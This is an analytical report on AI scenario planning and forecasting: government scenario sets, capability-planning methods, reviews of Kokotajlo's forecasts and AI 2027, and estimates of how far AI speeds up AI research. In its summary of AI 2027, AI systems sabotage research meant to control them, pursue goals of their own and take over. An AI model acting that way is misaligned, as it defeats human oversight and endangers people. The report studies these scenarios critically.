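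The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for hospitals and care homes. It assumed high capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, leaving out the two slower scenarios. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI industry to check that the results were credible. Using only three scenarios kept the exercise manageable, but the choice is questionable because a plan that relies on AI to relieve staff shortages most needs testing in a future where AI falls short of expectations.

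Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, collected 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. These questions have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The researchers eliminated many combinations by ruling out particular pairs of answers, each of which appears in a quarter of the 512.

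Some of those rules are open to argument. One excluded an arms race between the United States and China unless AI could already automate AI research, assuming that governments would not otherwise treat AI as a top security priority. But governments might well race for a capability they expect and do not yet have. Another rule removed futures in which powerful downloadable models cause no large-scale misuse. The researchers excluded these because they thought them less useful to policymakers, not because they thought them unlikely.

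The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* presents five scenarios with ten endings. Twenty outside experts with no direct ties to industry commented on drafts. The arms-race scenario originally led to open conflict, but their comments persuaded the researchers to add an ending in which the rivalry settles into a long stand-off. Each scenario includes yearly figures for the largest training run and an AI research benchmark, which make the scenarios easier to compare with actual events.

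Both organisations chose scenarios partly for how instructive they would be, and the first UK set deliberately included no mostly benign scenario. The share of scenarios that end badly therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a bad outcome is.

### From futures to a list of preparations

A scenario may describe an AI crisis vividly but leave out which powers and staff a government would need. Mengesha and colleagues built a method for identifying these needs and tried it on four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. The method draws on robust decision-making but uses people's ratings instead of a computer model.

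The team wanted scenarios as different from one another as possible. Of the US government's 15 National Planning Scenarios, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of preparations that officials drew from them. To avoid a similar skew, the team chose three axes with two ends each for every class of threat. For cyberattacks, these were whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three axes give eight combinations, and the team looked for a published scenario to fit each one. Four classes of threat should yield 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

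The team then listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do, each made up of an action and a target, such as cutting off the deployment of an AI system. For each scenario, raters asked whether it called for that capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings:

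| Decision rule | A scenario counts in a capability's favour if the capability... |
|---|---|
| No regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | meets the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human survival |

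The decisive-only rule produced a different ranking from the usual one, which puts institutional readiness and joint international action near the top. Mobilising institutions met this rule in 4% of scenarios and cutting off deployment in 32% (one scenario and nine, if the total is 28). Coordination helps in almost any crisis but seldom ends one, so a government that prepared only the measures that are useful most often could be well organised but unable to cut off deployment.

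In some loss-of-control scenarios, the team rated 12 of the 13 capabilities as indispensable, so preparing only 11 of those 12 might achieve little. If a government had a 90% chance of having each one ready, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 28% chance of having all 12 ready.

The team's own members gave the ratings, covering only 13 of the 65 capabilities and rating each at most twice. In a full exercise, several experts would rate each of about 1,800 pairs of capability and scenario. The team tried language models as raters, but says they must first be checked against experts.

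The ranking also depends on assumptions about how likely the scenarios are. The team gives every scenario equal weight, so adding ten more cyberattacks to the library would raise the ranking of capabilities useful against cyberattacks. The team also compared its crises with the UK government's five futures. Every crisis could happen in at least two of them, but few fitted the future called Slow Burn. Somebody convinced that AI will progress slowly would therefore have much less reason to follow the ranking.

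### Starting from a wanted outcome

Exploratory scenarios usually leave out the choices of the government that will use them, while goal-led scenarios are mostly about those choices. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, presents a goal-led scenario called Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040.

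The AI Futures Project writes policies out as stories because, as its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains, many proposals sound sensible until somebody tries to describe, step by step, how they would make the world better. In one of the group's drafts, two countries agreed to pause AI development before AI became a superhuman programmer. The writers then realised that neither country could reliably check whether the other had stopped, because much of the technology for checking did not exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it.

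This kind of scrutiny helps writers find missing steps, but only those they know enough to notice. One reader who replied to the announcement argued that Plan A assumes political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. He also asked why the US government would leave such powerful companies in private hands. These objections are serious because the plan's hardest steps are political.

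According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the writers put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Any long plan will have a low probability of success. If five steps must succeed in turn and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plan has a 17% chance. Plan A could still be the best plan available, but its supporters should also write scenarios in which it stops halfway, for example with American companies held back after the agreement with China has collapsed.

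### Role-play

Whoever writes a scenario decides what every character does, so a rival government may behave more conveniently than a real one would. In a role-play, other people make the rival's decisions. Shahar Avin and colleagues developed Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies, choosing what to research and which policies to pursue. Facilitators work out the consequences.

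*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over four years. In these games, races between teams were destabilising, and good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last.

The game's designers decide how dangerous a race is, so a bad ending partly reflects what they already believed. The players' choices are better evidence. Kesten Green (2002), in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations*, tested role-play on six conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute. People using unaided judgement predicted the actual decision 28% of the time, game theorists 37%, and groups who acted out the roles 64%. Those conflicts had few parties and a short list of possible decisions. Role-play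 may therefore help a government anticipate how a rival would react to an AI breakthrough, but it is little help in predicting when the breakthrough will come.

### Signposts and triggers

The labour ministry's standby law works only if somebody notices which scenario is happening. A *signpost* is an observation, named in advance, that would show which scenario the world is moving towards. A useful signpost is much more likely in some scenarios than in others. News that AI has passed another professional exam would be a poor signpost because it fits all four of the ministry's scenarios.

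Office redundancies would distinguish The Rush from Better Tools, but not Better Tools from Behind Glass, because most clerks keep their jobs in both. The ministry therefore also needs a signpost for capability, such as the share of a fixed sample of real office assignments that AI completes acceptably. Telling those two futures apart matters because Behind Glass could turn into The Rush within months if a court ruling or a new law removed the barriers to adoption.

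Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on triggers for reassessing plans. Their two examples are AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. After either event, planners who expected slow progress should revise their assumptions. The software trigger may have been met almost immediately, when agents wrote the web browsers and compilers that Cotra described in March 2026. Whether those projects count depends on details the trigger doesn't define, such as how precisely people may specify the project and how often the agent must succeed.

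The same RAND review warns against treating indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a policy. AI systems have already passed professional exams and gained users very quickly, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The triggers are consistent with this advice if they only commit officials to a prompt review and let them choose the response. That commitment is weaker than an AI company's safety threshold, which specifies the safeguard in advance. It seems adequate for job losses that build up over years but too weak for a model that can already break into computer systems.

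Like the standby law, better unemployment insurance and retraining schemes have to be in place before job losses appear, because Sarma and colleagues expect them to take years of legislative and administrative work.

Signposts and the scenarios behind them need regular updating. In a table of indicators from early 2026, RAND rated AI's ability to autonomously carry out complex operations such as cyberattacks as limited. By September, OpenAI had given Astra its highest rating for hacking ability. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the National Planning Scenarios of the mid-2000s kept shaping American preparations long after the threats had changed.

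### Growth forecasts under three paces of progress

Forecasters can put numbers on scenarios by estimating what would happen under each one. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described three paces of AI progress up to 2030 and asked people how likely each was and what would happen to the US economy in each case. The descriptions covered what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, and left respondents to judge how quickly employers would use it. The researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

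One question was about labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in 2025.

| Pace of progress | Example of what AI can do by 2030 | Economists' probability | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day | 39% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | Almost all the freelance software jobs that take five days | 47% | 57.0% |
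| Rapid | Surpass all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers | 14% | 55.0% |

InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reproduces the participation forecasts. Weighting them by the economists' probabilities gives 57.6%. This is close to the economists' unconditional forecast of 58%, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, so their answers are at least consistent with one another.

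The median economist expected the economy to be growing by 3.5% a year in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, and by 2.5% with no assumption about AI progress. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* puts the economists' forecast at 2% if progress was slow, and the AI experts' forecast at 5.3% if it was rapid. Economists who expected modest growth argued that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that the population is ageing. The economists were far from certain, with an 80% range for growth after rapid progress that ran from 1% a year, which would double the economy in 70 years, to 7%, which would double it in ten.

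Economists in the survey also forecast how policies would work within a scenario. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected participation to fall by 3.5 percentage points by 2030, to 59.1%. They thought a retraining programme would add back about one point, less than a third of the loss. Almost 72% of them supported such a programme, but they gave it only a 10% chance of becoming policy.

Differences between the scenarios accounted for only 5.2% of the variance in the study's forecasts, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). The rest was variation within each scenario. Even if everyone learned which pace of progress would occur, most of the disagreement about the economy would remain. On this evidence, a labour ministry would learn more from watching how employers use AI than from another benchmark.

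However, the figure probably understates how much capability matters. The three descriptions stop at 2030, while many of the forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who imagine rapid progress until 2030 may expect very different AI systems twenty years later, and the calculation would count that as a disagreement about economics. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one respondent may have pictured an excellent office worker and another a machine that outperforms every scientist. Asking the same people to describe the AI they expect in 2050 would help separate disagreements about capability from disagreements about economics.

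## How have AI scenarios held up, and how do they mislead?

Planners don't expect every scenario in a set to come true, so nobody can judge the UK government's five futures right or wrong. But scenario forecasts make dated predictions that readers can check. Daniel Kokotajlo was the lead writer of the two best-known ones about AI. The first, written in 2021, covers a period that is nearly over, and more than half of the period that AI 2027 covers in most detail has passed.

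### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He wrote the most plausible history of 2022 he could think of, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

| In the story | In the world |
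|---|---|
| 2023: AI revenue can repay training costs within about a year | Roughly right |
| 2024: the US and China fight over chips with export controls | Right, but the controls came in 2022 |
| 2024: new factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong: the factories were late and the shortage grew |
| 2025: companies care less about bigger models and more about letting models work longer before answering | Right |
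| 2025: AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as experts | An AI did well in 2022, against people who did not know it was an AI |
| 2026: AI assistants do serious economic work | Right |
| 2026: AI propaganda and censorship have split the internet into four political territories | Wrong |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside review, graded 35 of the scenario's claims about 2022 to 2024. By its yearly counts, 19 were right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. The fully right share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. These figures are rough because the reviewer spent about an hour on the grading and included easy claims such as "The hype is building".

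The reviewer also noticed that technical claims did better than claims about society, and 2026 fits that pattern. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo how he had foreseen AI agents. Kokotajlo said he had kept asking what the obvious next step was for existing technology. For society, he had extended the politics of 2021, when large technology companies were moderating speech heavily and seemed to lean left. He expected them to use AI to moderate speech and conservatives to build their own internet in response. Instead, many of the companies became neutral or changed sides.

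The story also has gaps. It barely mentions programming, which became one of the main uses of AI. Kokotajlo expected developers to make agents by training language models on games, but they mostly used coding, mathematics and web research. In his story, the AI systems of 2025 have almost no useful ideas of their own, and no AI in 2026 does anything like solving a famous mathematical problem or breaking into a hardened browser.

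This is still an impressive record for a five-year forecast, but it is harder to judge what it implies about Kokotajlo's next forecast. People remember this scenario because it did well, and if fifty people had written one in 2021, the best would have looked prescient partly by luck. The good record up to 2026 also doesn't test the most dramatic part, which Kokotajlo left unpublished. He later explained that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over that year, and that readers who expected general AI to be decades away had found the published years reasonable without seeing where they led.

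### How AI 2027 was written

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, AI 2027. He worked on it full time with Eli Lifland, a superforecaster, and Thomas Larsen, who had run a policy group. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. They drew on trends, war games and comments from about a hundred readers, and published the scenario in April 2025.

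In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that is especially good at AI research. By early 2027 its systems have nearly automated coding, and China steals one. AI then improves itself, going from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

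The story splits at that vote. If the committee votes to continue, AI with goals of its own spreads through government and industry, builds a robot economy and kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. If it votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer design and barely keeps control. The writers thought the first ending more likely. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said they added the second partly so that readers wouldn't think they were too sure of disaster. They had also tried to write an ending with a comfortable margin of safety for humanity, but could not make the politics believable.

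The writers had to include some unlikely events, knowing that each one would probably be wrong, because a story made only of the most likely event at each step would be unusually calm. Lifland explained this with the example of a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. In any given month, most likely nothing extraordinary happens, but over three years the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%.

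The year in the title was close to the writers' *mode*, the single most likely year, and earlier than their *median*, the year by which they saw a 50% chance. The two can differ when a forecast spreads some probability over many later years. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 15% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% during 2027, 17% during 2028 and smaller chances in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2028, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%.

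When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for general AI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when work on the scenario began, and moving the plot would have taken a lot of rewriting. Alexander suggested in his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, that people read the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast.

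Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction for that exact year. In early 2026, several newspapers compared the old mode (the single most likely year) with newer medians and model results, some based on Lifland's estimates, and reported the difference as a change in Kokotajlo's forecast. His own median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

### The dispute over the timelines model

AI 2027's research appendices included a model of when companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does a researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply. The physicist and blogger titotal examined the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025).

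The main objection concerns a curve to which the forecasters gave a probability of about 40%. AI's time horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the reduction, the time needed for endless doublings is

T₀ + (1 − α)T₀ + (1 − α)²T₀ + … = T₀/α

which here is 45 months. The starting point doesn't appear in the result. An AI that began with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach 15 minutes after 44 months and infinity one month later. A model with this property can produce an early date almost regardless of what AI can do today, and titotal found little argument for choosing it over other accelerating curves.

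The write-up also misleadingly described fitting a curve to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, when the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared a graph comparing new METR results with a curve that Alexander called AI 2027's prediction, but no version of the model had produced that curve. Lifland compared the curve with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that it did not represent them.

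Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward and promised corrections. They defended using judgement where no data exist, and argued that publishing the least bad model lets others improve it. They also said that, if one accepted the rest of the model, removing the accelerating curve would lower the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 but leave it above 10%. By July 2025 Lifland had moved his median for general AI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the critique but argues that in places it demands too close a match with past data.

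Most of titotal's criticism of the model seems right, but the model did not generate the story. Lifland told Filan that the timelines appendix mainly explained the team's reasoning, and that they changed little in the plot because of it. The model's flaws therefore don't refute the story, but they do mean that readers who believed in 2027 because of the graphs were relying on the writers' judgement.

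Later measurements have been closer to the forecasters' predictions than to a cautious reading of the trend. Starting from 15 minutes in early 2025, an 80% time horizon that doubled every seven months, as METR estimated, would reach one hour after 14 months. Steady doubling every 4.5 months gives 2.2 hours, and the disputed curve gives 2.9, before any allowance for AI speeding up research. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. This is good evidence that growth was fast, but it can't show that growth will keep accelerating, because the two faster curves are still close together and METR had revised its tests in the meantime.

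### Measuring the pace

In February 2026 the writers graded their predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. The 65% is a *pace multiplier*. A simple way to calculate one is

m = s/a

where a is the time since publication and s is the time the scenario needed to reach the value that the world has now reached. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and $500 billion in October. The scenario had a $500 billion company by June. The world took six months to cover two months of the story, so m is about 0.33.

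Other measures gave very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. For coding time horizons, the multiplier was 0.66 against the mistaken graph and 1.04 against a typical run of the original model that reached superhuman coding on the story's date. The 1.04 figure is a fair test of the model, but anyone scoring the published prediction should use 0.66, because the public had seen the mistaken graph.

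The average depends on how the graders group the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred to average within each category first, which counts computing power once and gives 58–66%. If the seven predictions about computing power had all been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged 53%. Grouping by category seems the better choice, since buying chips on schedule is weak evidence of what AI can do with them.

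These choices matter because the multiplier can turn the story into a new forecast. An event s months into the scenario arrives after s/m months in the world:

| Pace multiplier | The scenario's start of 2027 arrives | Its end of 2027, with superintelligence, arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 0.75 | Summer 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 0.84 | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

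All of these dates assume a constant pace. The AI Futures Project expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so it moved the 65% forecast to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The story's final year also depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research, so measurements from 2025 could hardly test it.

In August 2026 the project graded the scenario again and got 70–90%, depending on the measures and method, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. Part of the rise may have come from the graders dropping expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst misses. They would have had to grade the same measures both times to show that progress had sped up.

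The average leaves out some of the most important claims. AI 2027 put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but by February the graders thought the leading American company was zero to two months ahead. In the story's better ending, the company survives by using a few months of its lead to work on safety. Without that lead, it would need its competitors to slow down too. The story also has China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. But Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before AI 2027 predicted an AI could. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a review of a different AI forecast, points out that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, which biases any scorecard against strategic claims that may matter more.

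### Why detail persuades

Every detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true exactly as written, just as every extra step makes Plan A less likely to succeed. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only 11%. Readers tend to find a story more likely as details are added, because each step gives a reason for the next.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this *conjunction effect* in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% of one group of students chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Critics replied that people may read plain "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a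 feminist".

Another of the experiments, which tested forecasters, is harder to dismiss. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional analysts at a forecasting conference about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group, whose version included a cause they could picture, gave an average of 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%. Each analyst saw only one version, so none could have misread it by contrast with the other.

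Philip Tetlock found a related problem when experts worked through several scenarios. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which specialists considered possible futures for countries such as Canada, including Quebec's secession. After imagining in detail how each future could come about, they raised their probabilities so much that those for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. Open-minded experts who drew on many ideas had been the better forecasters, but they showed the strongest effect because they could find a believable route to almost any outcome.

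Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% only partly corrects the error. Suppose an expert gives three outcomes 60%, 25% and 15%, and after a scenario exercise gives them 60%, 40% and 35%. Dividing by the total of 135% produces 44%, 30% and 26%. The least likely outcome has still risen from 15% to 26% without any new evidence. Experts can reduce this risk by writing down their probabilities before the exercise and changing them afterwards only for a reason they can state.

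Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps can also mislead by making the outcome seem too unlikely, because other routes may lead to it. Five independent routes to a disaster, each with an 11% chance, give a 44% chance that at least one of them happens. Lifland put the chance that AI would acquire the particular goals it has in AI 2027 at perhaps 10–20%, but he didn't think a takeover depended on those goals. A critic who shows that one step is unlikely still has to consider how many other scenarios end the same way.

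### What a set leaves out

Several scenarios can seem to cover the full range of possibilities but share an assumption that nobody has checked. AI 2027's two endings differ in whether humanity survives, but in both, AI improves explosively in 2027, and the United States and China then make a deal that puts one kind of AI in charge. When Filan asked about a future with many competing AI systems, Lifland said he hadn't been thinking about that many. Someone who planned only for these two endings would be unprepared for that future, or for slow progress.

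Critics' scenarios can also share assumptions. To show how little METR's measurements settled, titotal drew six curves through them, with superhuman coders arriving in under a year, in ten years or never. As titotal acknowledges, most of the six assume that current trends continue and that time horizons are a reasonable measure of progress. The Centre for Future Generations states the assumption its scenarios share, which is that no business-as-usual future remains because existing AI is already enough to transform society, so a reader who doubts this can discount the whole set. To find a hidden assumption, planners can list everything their scenarios have in common and write another scenario in which the most important item is false.

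Vague scenarios have the opposite weakness, since nothing can count against them. Kokotajlo's 2021 story described AI propaganda at length but gave no measure of its effect. He told Collier that he had basically missed on this, but also that it was hard to know, because propagandists don't publish their results. The effect might be exactly as large as he had written, or close to zero. AI 2027 gave numbers for most things, but these could still leave the result unclear. It used a public survey to track how much people cared about AI, and when the survey results barely changed, the writers wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure.

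A scenario can also be clear and plausible but have no effect on anyone's plans. Pierre Wack of Shell wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 that the company's early scenarios had interested its managers but failed to change behaviour in much of the organisation. In July 2004, American officials rehearsed their response to a fictional hurricane that flooded New Orleans. They had not finished the resulting plans when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

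### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Defenders of scenarios say they shouldn't be graded on accuracy, because they are written to help people prepare, not to predict. This is a good defence of an exploratory set such as the UK government's. It only partly covers AI 2027, which was presented as a best guess, and whose pace Lifland and his co-authors use to revise their forecasts. Lifland makes the more modest case that a concrete story gives people something to disagree with. He was disappointed that few good rival scenarios followed, even though AI 2027 got far more attention than he had expected.

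Writing a scenario can raise questions its author would not otherwise have asked. Kokotajlo told Collier that he thought about how chatbots would talk about their own feelings only because his story had reached the point where millions of users would be asking them. He predicted that companies would start with flat denials and that some would later move to more nuanced answers, which is roughly what happened. Nobody had posed that question in 2021, so no forecasting platform could have scored it.

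If scenarios are meant to prepare people, they should lead to better decisions, but there is little evidence on whether they do. Paul Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, found that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after building scenarios. That is usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, found in an experiment that scenario planning made management students less easily swayed by how a problem was worded. The students also rated their decisions as better, but this is weaker evidence because people tend to think well of decisions they have put effort into.

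In the most relevant study, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) asked working transport planners to judge investments before and after using scenarios. After using a single scenario, planners rated an investment higher if it did well in that scenario and lower if it did badly. Planners who used several scenarios came to prefer more flexible options. These findings are a reason for a ministry to read AI 2027 alongside scenarios that disagree with it.

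None of these studies followed the decisions long enough to see whether they turned out well. A government could test this cheaply by randomly assigning departments to receive a set of AI scenarios, a list of forecasts or both, then checking two years later which departments had prepared for what happened.

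## What did the three methods say about AI speeding up AI research?

AI that helps build better AI could accelerate progress, leaving less time to act on any warning. Scenario writers, forecasters and safety testers have all quantified this effect, but they measure different things. *Researcher uplift* is how much more one person gets done with AI than without it. *Research speed-up* is how much faster a company finds better ways to build AI than it would without AI's help. *Capability growth* is how fast the company's models improve compared with an earlier period, whatever the cause.

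People often quote one of these as if it were another. A researcher who writes code three times as fast may still wait a week for an experiment to finish, so her uplift can be much larger than the research speed-up. Capabilities can also grow faster without any research speed-up if her company buys more chips.

### AI 2027's number

AI 2027, a scenario forecast from April 2025, describes a leading company that improves its methods faster with AI than it would without it: 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, 1.9 times as fast by the end of that year, and about three times as fast in January 2027. These figures allow for slow experiments but leave out gains from extra computing power. When the writers graded the scenario in February 2026, they judged that the real speed-up was behind the forecast.

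### Measuring one person's work

The best experiment available at that time had found that AI slowed programmers down. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) puts the slowdown at about 20%, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, using data from February to June 2025. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

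METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, but AI had become too popular for the design to work. Many more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Some participants left tasks unfinished when METR had ruled out using AI on those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several AI agents at once struggled to report how long each task took. The trial gave an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low.

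Refusals can distort such a result considerably. Suppose a programmer has two sets of tasks that take equally long without AI, and AI makes her three times as fast at the first set and 1.1 times as fast at the second. Overall, AI makes her about 1.6 times as fast. If she keeps the first set out of the trial because she doesn't want to do those tasks without AI, the measured speedup will be only 1.1 times. The refusals were a sign that AI had become useful, though they did not show how useful.

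Anthropic published a different measure, the amount of code its engineers produce. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed about eight times as many lines a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that an eightfold increase still implies an uplift of more than 2 under every standard economic model he tried, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

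One such model multiplies coding and other work together, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If the power for coding is one half and other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much output. If half of the new code is padding, output rises only √4, or 2, times. The result depends heavily on the quality of the code, which a line count doesn't measure.

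Speed is also different from value, since people may spend the time they save on work that was not worth doing before. METR (2026) therefore asked technical workers about speed and value separately in a survey that May.

### What forecasters expected of 2026

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

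In April, Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity uplift from AI at about 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what that could mean. On one reading, Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff gave up AI but could work four hours for every hour that passed, including in meetings. The post calls an uplift of that size very unlikely.

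The public data were ambiguous. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published the same month, fitted several curves to four measures of capability, tested how well each curve predicted data it had not seen, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures. Epoch AI traced the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But human researchers could have made that advance without much help from AI, so faster capability growth did not yet show that AI was speeding up research. By May, Todd thought Anthropic might be starting to see such a speed-up, but that it was too early to tell (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

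These forecasters worked mostly from released models, while the best evidence was inside the companies. Greenblatt's range now looks too low, but it was reasonable given what outsiders could see.

### METR's objections in May

Anthropic had published its own assessment in February 2026, arguing that Claude Opus 4.6, and any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument drew on a survey of how staff used the model.

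METR reviewed the argument in May and found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were crude, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what people had learned since the model's release, including from METR's own tests.

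METR also objected that Anthropic had focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. This was the most useful warning in the review, because six months later METR concluded that such a speedup was probably happening.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, training records and staff numbers, and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

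The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's early scores were unusually low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was.

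The trend also depends on three models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter dprkay reworked METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the data quite well.

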